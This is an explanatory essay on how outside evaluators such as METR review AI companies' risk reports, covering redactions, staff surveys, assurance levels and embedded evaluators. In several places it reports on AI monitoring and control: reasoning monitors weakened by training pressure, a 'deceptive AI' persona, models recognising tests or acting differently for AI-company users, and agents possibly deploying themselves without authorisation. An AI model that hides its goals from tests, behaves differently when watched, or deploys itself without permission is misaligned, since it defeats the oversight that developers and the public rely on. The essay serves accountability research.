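A reviewer who reads a company's documents sees only what the company hands over. To reduce this problem, METR wrote an assurance checklist of the assumptions its assessment would depend on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain its answer. METR had used a similar list with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5.

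Some of the assumptions were about the model. One was that Anthropic had not trained it in a way that would silently reduce an ability relevant to the thresholds. Another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately perform badly at any point in training, and that Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught this. Others were about METR's position, such as that its access was good enough to get performance comparable to the best Anthropic had seen internally. A broader assumption was that Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how capable the model might be of dangerous autonomous action.

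A company that hands over documents can leave out an awkward fact without saying anything false, but with a checklist it has to confirm or deny a written statement. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, which would give anyone who knew an answer was wrong the chance to object.

METR then asked to interview employees who had not yet seen the answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact these volunteers and other employees privately. By the time the review appeared, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that person's beliefs and the company's answers.

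One interview is a weak check. If one in five of the relevant employees knew a fact that contradicted an answer, interviewing one employee at random would have a 20% chance of reaching someone who knew it, and interviewing ten would have an 89% chance. The true odds could be worse, because volunteers are not a random sample and a person who knows the fact may not mention it.

METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers, or even say which assumptions the company had confirmed. Readers know only what METR asked and that Anthropic responded to every item.

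### An answer that Anthropic had to revise

METR followed up on five matters, one of which led Anthropic to revise several sections of the report. Anthropic's argument relied partly on reading the model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. This is less reliable if training has rewarded or penalised the reasoning itself, because the model may learn to write whatever scores well. In its checklist response, Anthropic had told METR that this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that it may not have been. Anthropic later published information about how it had handled the problem in Opus 4 and two newer models.

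A member of the public could not have obtained this correction, because the original answer was never public. The episode also shows the limits of a checklist, since the first answer summarized something Anthropic had not examined closely enough and would have stood if METR had accepted it. METR gives no sign that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, but the same kind of mistake could remain in answers that METR did not pursue.

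Another follow-up concerned effective compute, an estimate of how much computation a developer would have needed to reach a model's performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic used it to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic gave METR the estimates and some detail on the method, but METR could not directly verify the estimates. The public version omits them. METR said that they and some details about how Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 differ were the only redacted content material to its assessment.

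The remaining questions were about the accuracy of Anthropic's monitoring, a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model, and whistleblowing. Anthropic supplied evidence on the first two. On whistleblowing, it said that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety policy related to sabotage.

### From 23 issues to 12

METR graded its objections by their effect on the report's conclusion. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion, a significant issue created meaningful uncertainty about a claim but did not overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue was likely to affect it. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor issues, 3 significant issues and no critical issues.

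Some of the final 12 were new, so Anthropic's revisions and explanations must have resolved more than 11 of the original 23. The drop is weak evidence about the models, which were the same throughout. It reflects a better argument, or better-stated evidence, for a conclusion Anthropic had already reached.

Three significant issues remained. METR doubted that the model's written reasoning would necessarily reveal misaligned goals. It thought that the model's ability to recognise tests might have affected the results more than Anthropic allowed for. It also could not tell how Anthropic had decided how complex certain kinds of sabotage would have to be. METR nevertheless accepted the overall conclusion, largely because earlier models had given no cause for alarm and because Opus 4 had limited abilities, a reason that becomes weaker with each more capable model.

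Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could read METR's text before publication. METR understood informally that Anthropic would review it to catch leaks of confidential information, not to approve the conclusions. Anthropic made no changes, and METR reported that it had not softened its conclusions or tone because of the review.

### What "the redactions are justified" means

Anthropic (2025) said it removed text from the pilot report that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify doing so. METR and the Stress-Testing team saw the full text, and Anthropic asked both to comment on the redactions.

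METR judged them on four criteria:

- **Scope** is the general nature and extent of what is missing. METR found the redactions relatively small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains models, how model generations differ, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred.
- **Justification** asks whether the stated reasons fit the removed text. METR thought that they did.
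- **Balance** weighs the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency. METR found the balance reasonable, because publishing the passages would have brought little benefit to transparency or safety, and might have done harm.
- **Materiality** asks whether a redaction bears on any of the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report. METR went slightly further and also named the redacted content that was material to its own assessment.

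METR thought it was right to withhold the effective-compute estimate from the public report, although the estimate had helped persuade it. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a note to the report disclosing that it had shared such an estimate. Readers therefore know that the estimate exists and that METR has seen it, but they cannot judge it for themselves.

The finding also applies only to text that Anthropic wrote and then removed. If a company never puts a sensitive fact into its report, there is no redaction to assess. A reader can conclude from "the redactions are justified" that the marked gaps contain what the company says they contain, and that a knowledgeable outsider thinks it reasonable to leave them out. The finding doesn't establish whether the report's conclusion is correct, a question METR answered separately.

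### The reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026, METR also reviewed Anthropic's new sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's broader risk report of February 2026. Anthropic argued in that section that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research in any field.

| | October 2025: pilot sabotage report | March 2026: Opus 4.6 sabotage report | May 2026: automated research section |
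|---|---|---|---|
| Main unpublished evidence | Full report, internal critique, test data, evidence for a threshold ruling, checklist answers | Full report, internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Supplement with an internal review, monitoring results and survey questions, plus material from the March review |
| Checklist and staff interviews | Full checklist, one interview | Neither mentioned | Neither mentioned |
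| Redactions put to METR | Relatively small passages | Five passages | None |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Advance reading, no changes | Advance reading and a veto, one issue reworded | Advance reading and a veto, no redactions |
| METR's view of the conclusion | Agrees | Agrees, but several supporting claims are weak | Agrees, but Anthropic's evidence is inadequate |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives more detail about redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of the five redacted passages as intellectual property and one as a public safety matter. METR accepted that disclosing any of them would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. However, it said that one passage labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public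 safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It also said Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

Anthropic also privately gave METR information that does not appear in the risk report, even in redacted form, and METR did not review whether each omission was appropriate. For example, Anthropic disclosed that its experiments on one test of covert behaviour had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse on the test than the published result suggested. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the report's other experiments.

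METR marked some objections as "resolved by private correspondence". For instance, it had asked why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models, and dropped the objection after Anthropic explained the cause. Readers can see the objection and that METR was satisfied, but not the explanation. The label is useful because METR could have deleted the objection without comment, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on that point.

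METR also started publishing its review of the original draft. It reviewed the version it received on 11 February and the revision it received on 3 March. Between the two reviews, it removed 2 significant and 6 minor issues. It also changed its rating from "mostly agree" to "agree" for Anthropic's claim that its current training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous goals. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the February review, because it assesses the report as originally submitted. With both versions, a reader can see which arguments needed repair, whereas the pilot review gave only the totals.

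METR agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. It also wrote that it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is reasonable to consider, but Anthropic did not have it when it decided to release the model.

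### The staff survey behind a "below threshold" verdict

The May review is the most relevant to unpublished thresholds. Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to decide that the model could not automate AI research. The key question was whether, with modest improvements to the tools around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

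Anthropic gave METR the survey questions in confidence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. Respondents who put the chance at 1% and at 49% would have ticked the same box. Sixteen such answers could support "probably not", but they could not show that the risk was very low. The 50% line was in effect a cut-off inside the test, and METR needed the questionnaire to judge what it meant.

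Five of the 16 had initially answered differently. Three thought that the model was likely to reach that level, and two thought that it already had. Anthropic followed up with only those five, and said that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR warned that such follow-ups could push people towards answers that implied lower risk, although it found no reason in the summaries it saw to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing.

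METR expected Anthropic to correct that count, and again wrote one review of the original text and one that anticipated the changes. METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research.

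METR agreed with the verdict but found that Anthropic's published argument did not establish it. A reader who knows only about the agreement would think that the company had proved its point, while one who knows only that METR found the evidence inadequate might think that the model was dangerous.

METR was given no redactions to comment on in this review, down from five, yet its confidence in the published evidence also fell. The section it reviewed relied heavily on unpublished material: internal test suites, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and the survey. Elsewhere in the same risk report, Anthropic had redacted an entire appendix, including its title. A count of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how much a company is withholding.

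Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews. METR described this as part of a pilot and aims for future agreements to allow only the removal of confidential information. Anthropic let METR tell people that a review was under way, which would have made a veto noticeable. It also allowed the critical May review to be published without redactions. The advance reading of the March review led METR only to reword one minor issue, so that it revealed less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's.

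### Anthropic's rules for external review

Anthropic's current safety policy turns parts of this practice into rules. Version 3.4 allows Anthropic to give a "very high-level" reason when it discloses a redaction. It also requires an external reviewer to address the four criteria METR applied to redactions.

An external review is required only if a risk report meets two conditions. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. It must also be "significantly redacted", meaning the public version omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that a reader could not meaningfully decide whether to agree. Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee who oversees the policy), its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (outside trustees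 who choose some of its directors) can each make that judgement.

The definition of "significantly redacted" is good because it depends on what a reader can work out rather than on the number of words removed. The other condition, that the model has crossed the threshold, is harder to defend because Anthropic itself judges whether it is met, and that judgment is one of the things an outsider would most want to check. If the company wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, the policy does not require outside review of the report containing the mistake. The rule would not have required any of METR's three reviews.

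In November 2026, Anthropic's statements to investors differed from those in the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, which makes the trigger for external review less clear. Because version 3.4 attaches the duty to a model, someone could cite the system card to argue that no review is due. The policy's summary table lists external review among Anthropic's plans at that threshold without mentioning redactions, but according to a footnote, the table adds no commitments to those made elsewhere.

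The Trust can partly fill the gap. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an external review of any risk report, although the review may be private. Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust must approve them. Reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous capabilities, no financial interest in Anthropic, and no close personal relationships with anyone there. They should also have reasons to be candid. Anthropic says this would rule out a team whose income and reputation depend entirely on companies like Anthropic.

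Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights. Version 3.4 clarified that Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers, as long as each section has at least one. That could bring in specialists on biology or security, but no single outsider has to read the whole argument. A biology reviewer might accept that a filter works but never read another section that covers how often the company switches it off.

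Anthropic shares the report with reviewers within a week of giving it to its board and the Trust, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have usually approved the report before reviewers receive it, though the company hopes to move the review earlier. METR's experience suggests that 30 days is tight. It published the pilot review 69 days after the process began, and in the automated research case it took 52 days to submit its final versions. Only the March review was quicker, taking 21 days from first draft to submission.

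Delay matters because models change quickly. METR noted that the February report's conclusions about automated research, and therefore its own review, did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. When the policy's full procedure applies, reviewers can publish anything non-confidential, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. This is better for readers than the veto in METR's pilots.

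### Reports and incidents after May 2026

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, and the Trust did not ask for an external review of it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Mowshowitz notes that this review includes one of his own concerns, about developers managing whatever they know they will measure. The review may therefore have some value as criticism, but a model cannot be an independent check on the company that trained it.

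In this report Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a failure in its safeguards that, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), lasted eleven months, until April 2026. METR's reviews overlapped with that period, but they concerned sabotage and automated research. METR had stated that it did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. We cannot know whether a reviewer of those sections would have found the problem, but METR's agreement with the report does not cover the parts it did not examine.

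By February 2026, METR had begun a pilot assessment of four companies, and its report includes a short statement on whether redacted information was important to the conclusions. Members of Congress asked about a separate planned METR review of three incidents involving Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), asks whether Anthropic will publish METR's findings in full, and by what date. This is a good question to settle before a review starts, when neither side knows whether the findings will be embarrassing.

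MCNAIR (2026), another outside group, criticised Anthropic's verdict on chemical and biological risk from Claude Mythos 5.1. It appears to have worked from published documents, and had to write "to our knowledge" when it identified the newest automated test for advanced weapons work. A confidential reviewer could have asked Anthropic for the full list of tests, but a critic who signs no agreement can publish without anyone's permission.

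### Whether two reviews can show progress

METR reached nearly the same verdict on sabotage risk in October 2025 and March 2026, but this does not show that the risk stayed constant. The later review covered a different model, and Anthropic had replaced its three general claims with four and shortened its list of ways that sabotage could lead to catastrophe from nine to eight. The rating "very low" also covers a range, and the risk could have grown severalfold within it.

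Counting issues does not solve this. The final pilot review lists 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, while the March 2026 review of the revised report lists 6 significant issues and 9 minor ones. The increase could mean that Anthropic's argument had become weaker, that a more capable model was harder to defend, or that METR had become better at finding issues. A developer could also reduce the number by making fewer claims.

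The reasons behind the verdicts are more informative. In 2025 METR relied on Opus 4's limited abilities. By March 2026 it was also treating weeks of uneventful public use as evidence, and by May it would probably have rejected the conclusion on automated research if it had only had Anthropic's report. This suggests that it was becoming harder to show that a model was safe using the company's own evidence, which is only indirect evidence about how dangerous the models were. Mowshowitz reports that when Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, it attributed the more cautious level to increased uncertainty.

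Successive reviews could establish progress on narrower points if the reviewer repeated the same measurement. In March 2026, METR recommended that Anthropic extend its automatic monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% of use to nearly all of it. If a later reviewer confirmed that the monitor covered 90% of use and caught at least the same share of planted test cases as before, readers would know that this safeguard had improved. They would not need to see the monitor's code or the test cases, but the reviewer would have to check both figures rather than accept the company's.

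## How far an outside auditor's verdict can be relied on

An auditor who has read the hidden evidence can tell the public that a developer's claim is true. How much this should reassure people depends on how likely the auditor would have been to endorse the claim if it were false.

Suppose readers think there is a 10% chance that a developer is wrong when it says its model is below an unpublished threshold, and suppose the auditor would endorse a true claim 95% of the time. An auditor that mostly repeats what the developer tells it might also endorse a false claim 90% of the time, so its endorsement would lower the chance of error only from 10% to about 9.5%. If the auditor would endorse a false claim 30% of the time, the chance would fall to about 3.4%, and if it would do so 5% of the time, to about 0.6%.

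Readers cannot look these rates up for AI auditors, so they have to estimate them from the conditions of the audit. The main conditions are what the auditor can see and whether it has the right skills, can set its own criteria, is independent of the company, and can publish its findings.

### Access, skills and criteria

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that outside evaluators often get limited model access, information and time, which can make their results less rigorous. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI recently agreed to let SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, examine its Astra model for five business days before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but then got only four days. AEF-1, a set of minimum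 conditions that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A test this short can make a new model look safer than an older one that evaluators had longer to examine.

In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He also thinks an audit team needs someone to match each role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work.

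Few people have the skills to audit a leading AI developer. Andrew Freedman, who heads a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. People with these skills have often worked for a leading developer or have friends who do, so stricter independence rules can make the audit team less competent.

An auditor also needs some freedom to decide what counts as a good result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should choose their own metrics, methods for drawing out a model's abilities and criteria for success. This matters a great deal when the cut-off is secret, because an auditor that can only apply the company's procedure can say whether the score fell below the cut-off, but not whether the cut-off was sensible. The paper concedes that there is not yet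 a generally accepted set of criteria with enough detail, so two competent auditors with the same freedom could reach different verdicts.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade an audit by how much the auditor checked for itself rather than took on trust.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What it still takes on trust |
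|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of logs, records of computing use and decisions, safety arguments, past incidents, staff from several departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving it |
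| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of all models, relevant internal communications, and any system or decision it wants to examine | That its monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | That nobody has compromised the hardware supply chain or found an unknown flaw in the cryptographic tools |

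Consider what each level could establish about the claim "the model is below our unpublished cut-off".

At AAL-1, the auditor could run its own tests for a few weeks and report that it found no sign of the dangerous ability. The company might show it the cut-off and the official score, but the auditor would mostly accept both without checking them. If the company had raised the cut-off after seeing the score, the auditor would probably not find out. The public would learn that nothing obvious contradicts the company's claim.

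An AAL-2 auditor could repeat a sample of the company's tests and see whether the scores match. It could also check the decision records for evidence that the company set the cut-off before the results came in, and confirm that the company released the same model it tested. This is roughly what a reader would expect "independently audited" to mean. Such an audit would catch carelessness and selective use of good results, but not a determined effort to hide something.

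An AAL-2 verdict could also be true but misleading. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for auditing a company's most visible or best-behaved system and treating it as typical of the rest. A company's public model might be below the cut-off while a stronger model that only its staff use is above it. They also warn of "configuration drift", in which the company changes the system around a model after the audit, for example by giving the model a new tool.

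At AAL-3, the auditor could extend the claim to all of the company's models. Compute accounting, which tracks what a company uses its computing power for, would help the auditor detect a large undisclosed training run. Because the audit lasts for years, the auditor could also tell the public whether the cut-off had moved between models. The certificate would automatically stop being valid after a significant change.

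AAL-4 is for cases where the company, or a government behind it, may be trying to cheat. The paper suggests that it might one day be needed to verify a US-China agreement on AI safety standards. At this level, readers could rely on a verdict of "below the cut-off" without assuming that the company was honest.

The levels describe how sure the auditor is of its conclusion, and none of them guarantees that the cut-off is in the right place. An auditor could establish at AAL-4 that a model scored 44% against a cut-off of 50%, on a test that has little to do with real attacks. Readers therefore also need to know how demanding the test and cut-off were.

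In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets and auditors agreed on methods. They called the two highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". AAL-3 depends on compute accounting, which is technically difficult, and on continuous monitoring that auditors would still have to build. AAL-4 also requires hardware that can prove what it has been running, and several audit teams that share no tools or suppliers. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon.

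An AAL-1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, though these estimates are very uncertain. These are small sums for a company that spends billions on computing, so the main obstacles to such audits are probably secrecy and missing technology.

Staff at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would carry out such audits co-wrote the paper proposing the AAL scale, so they have an interest in arguing for more auditing. The paper does acknowledge that an engagement at AAL-1, the lowest level, would not qualify as an audit under some other fields' standards. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports had some features of AAL-2, but METR did not repeat the company's tests.

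### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the easiest case for studying an auditor's freedom to publish, because METR described the limits it had accepted. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company what could be made public, and then wrote a joint report. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments of themselves, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

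The design avoids some problems of a single-model audit. METR assessed companies rather than products and plans to repeat the assessments periodically instead of waiting for releases, so their scope includes powerful models that companies keep for internal use.

The companies had no right to approve the joint report, which is important because it left METR free to publish a bad overall verdict. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. The other terms were weaker, and they affect what the public can infer about progress.

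Any company could withdraw for any reason, without public notice, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company began the process and left. If, for example, four companies monitored 90%, 80%, 70% and 40% of their internal AI use, the average would be 70%. If the company at 40% dropped out of the next round and nothing else changed, the average would rise to 80%. Readers might notice that the company was missing, but would not know whether it had left because of what the evaluators found.

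The companies could also redact or anonymise their own information. METR noted these changes only where it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note. Since the companies chose what to remove, the missing details are more likely to be embarrassing than flattering. The main claims remained, so the cuts probably hide more of METR's evidence than of its conclusions.

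METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This made it easier for rivals to take part, but readers cannot tell which company has the weakest safeguards. In a later round, they might also be unable to tell whether all four had improved or one had improved greatly while another got worse.

METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is usually good practice, but METR says its need for good working relationships is one influence on these decisions. If it held criticism to a stricter standard than praise, its published assessment would be too favourable.

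All of these terms except the lack of a veto tend to make the companies look better, so a worrying conclusion in a report like this is more reliable than a reassuring one. METR hopes for clearer disclosure standards in future assessments. If it gets them, the bias may change, and the next report could look worse than this one even if the companies' practices haven't changed.

### Embedded evaluators: the promises

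In September 2026, several companies promised outsiders much more access. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies with access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. In reply, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access".

More than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the industry group AI Evaluator Forum. They ask that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also ask each company to admit several organisations and let them disclose where their conclusions differ.

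On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (as quoted by NPR) to assess their safety practices. A company could fulfil this pledge with a few weeks of AAL-1 testing or with years at AAL-3, so the pledge alone gives little idea of how far to trust the auditor's verdict.

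By the end of September OpenAI had also published principles for third-party assessments. Its earlier *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. Providing evidence is a more modest aim than verifying the claims, and the agreements OpenAI signed in November fall somewhere between the two.

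Apollo Research tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a company state its safety claims so that an evaluator can verify or falsify each one. This would make it harder for the company to satisfy an evaluator with general evidence of good practice. "Our model is below the cut-off" could be such a claim if the company specified the test, the date it fixed the cut-off, and the methods it used to bring out the model's abilities.

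An audit that follows Apollo's approach could miss a danger that the company makes no claim about. An AAL-3 auditor avoids this problem because it can look into anything that worries it.

### What the companies had delivered by December

The table shows the main arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Freedom to publish | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | One researcher each, accompanied on site; internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, with no right to disclose redactions | Ran from 21 July to 11 August; summary published in October |
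| METR at Anthropic | Six people with offices, company hardware and access close to that of in-house risk teams | No company veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Announced as under way on 15 October |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval | Under way in October |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Employee-like access planned | More limited than METR's at first | Early stage in October |
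| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months; agreed claims, models and periods; approved staff | Own conclusions, after redactions | Agreement announced on 16 November |
| METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Different parts of training and testing | Varies | Agreements announced on 16 November |

The summer pilot at OpenAI had the most restrictive publication terms. METR and Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, which shows that inside access can uncover real problems. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a summary. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

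METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the closest to the September promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Withholding the architecture keeps the arrangement below AAL-3, the level at which an auditor can see inside every model.

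Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible during the talks. METR can now say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it does not reveal the hidden text. Readers would then know that METR thought something important was missing. The terms of the OpenAI pilot did not allow such a statement.

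OpenAI's November agreements do not go as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. Apollo may talk only to employees OpenAI approves, although it can suggest names. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of feasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable.

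Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee told Apollo that the company had changed a test after seeing the result, but OpenAI refused to confirm this and Apollo found no other evidence. Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not tell readers what the employee had said.

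In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

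OpenAI is right that standards are lacking. But Altman had promised access like an employee's, and Anthropic had given METR something close to that a month before OpenAI announced its terms. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented its assessments as support for its commitments under the White House accord, and the assessments may well satisfy the accord, which calls for less than Altman promised.

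OpenAI's first assessments focus on how models behave during training and internal use, and on whether safeguards would catch bad behaviour. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by rewarded trial and error) and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. This work is useful, but it does not check the verdict that a model is below a biological or cyber threshold. Among the arrangements in the table, SecureBio's review of Anthropic comes closest to doing so, but SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

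By early December, only the summer pilot at OpenAI appears to have produced published findings. The other arrangements show that the companies are willing to admit evaluators, but it is too early to say whether they will accept an unwelcome verdict.

### Independence inside the building

Embedding an evaluator improves access but may weaken independence. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a badge, a desk and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

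Several safeguards reduce this risk without removing it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR keeps its embedded team's work from its researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Apollo Research excludes any employee with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. A company can also admit several organisations, so that a friendly evaluator has to publish alongside a more critical one. But embedding a team at Anthropic adds to METR's existing ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of these companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

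Embedding evaluators in an AI company may also affect their measurements. Transluce found that leading models behaved differently depending on who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI company. An evaluator using a company account might therefore see slightly better behavior than the public would. Evaluators can reduce this problem by also testing through ordinary accounts.

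### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and the financial arrangements differ. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly, but has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the firm's work. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

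Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's products to other companies. This appears to breach the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other commercial business. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the conflict. Accenture may keep its evaluation and sales work separate, but a critical report on Anthropic's models could still make it harder for another part of the firm to sell them.

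METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it receives access to unreleased models and free computing power. It has acknowledged that these give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. An evaluator that accepts no fee can still lose its ability to work if a company stops cooperating. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

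Outside audits of AI developers are usually compared to financial audits, in which a company pays an accounting firm to examine confidential records and publish an opinion. Financial auditing shows that private firms can keep secrets and still give the public useful information. Its well-known failures include Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron. Andersen was also earning consulting fees from Enron, and it approved accounts that concealed large debts. After Enron collapsed, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditors of listed companies and inspects their work.

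Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's credentials. They also want auditors to avoid consulting for the companies they audit, observe cooling-off periods when they change jobs, and not depend on one client for a material share of their income. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. A specialist firm with six equal clients would get about 17% from each, so a strict limit could be impractical in a field with so few leading developers.

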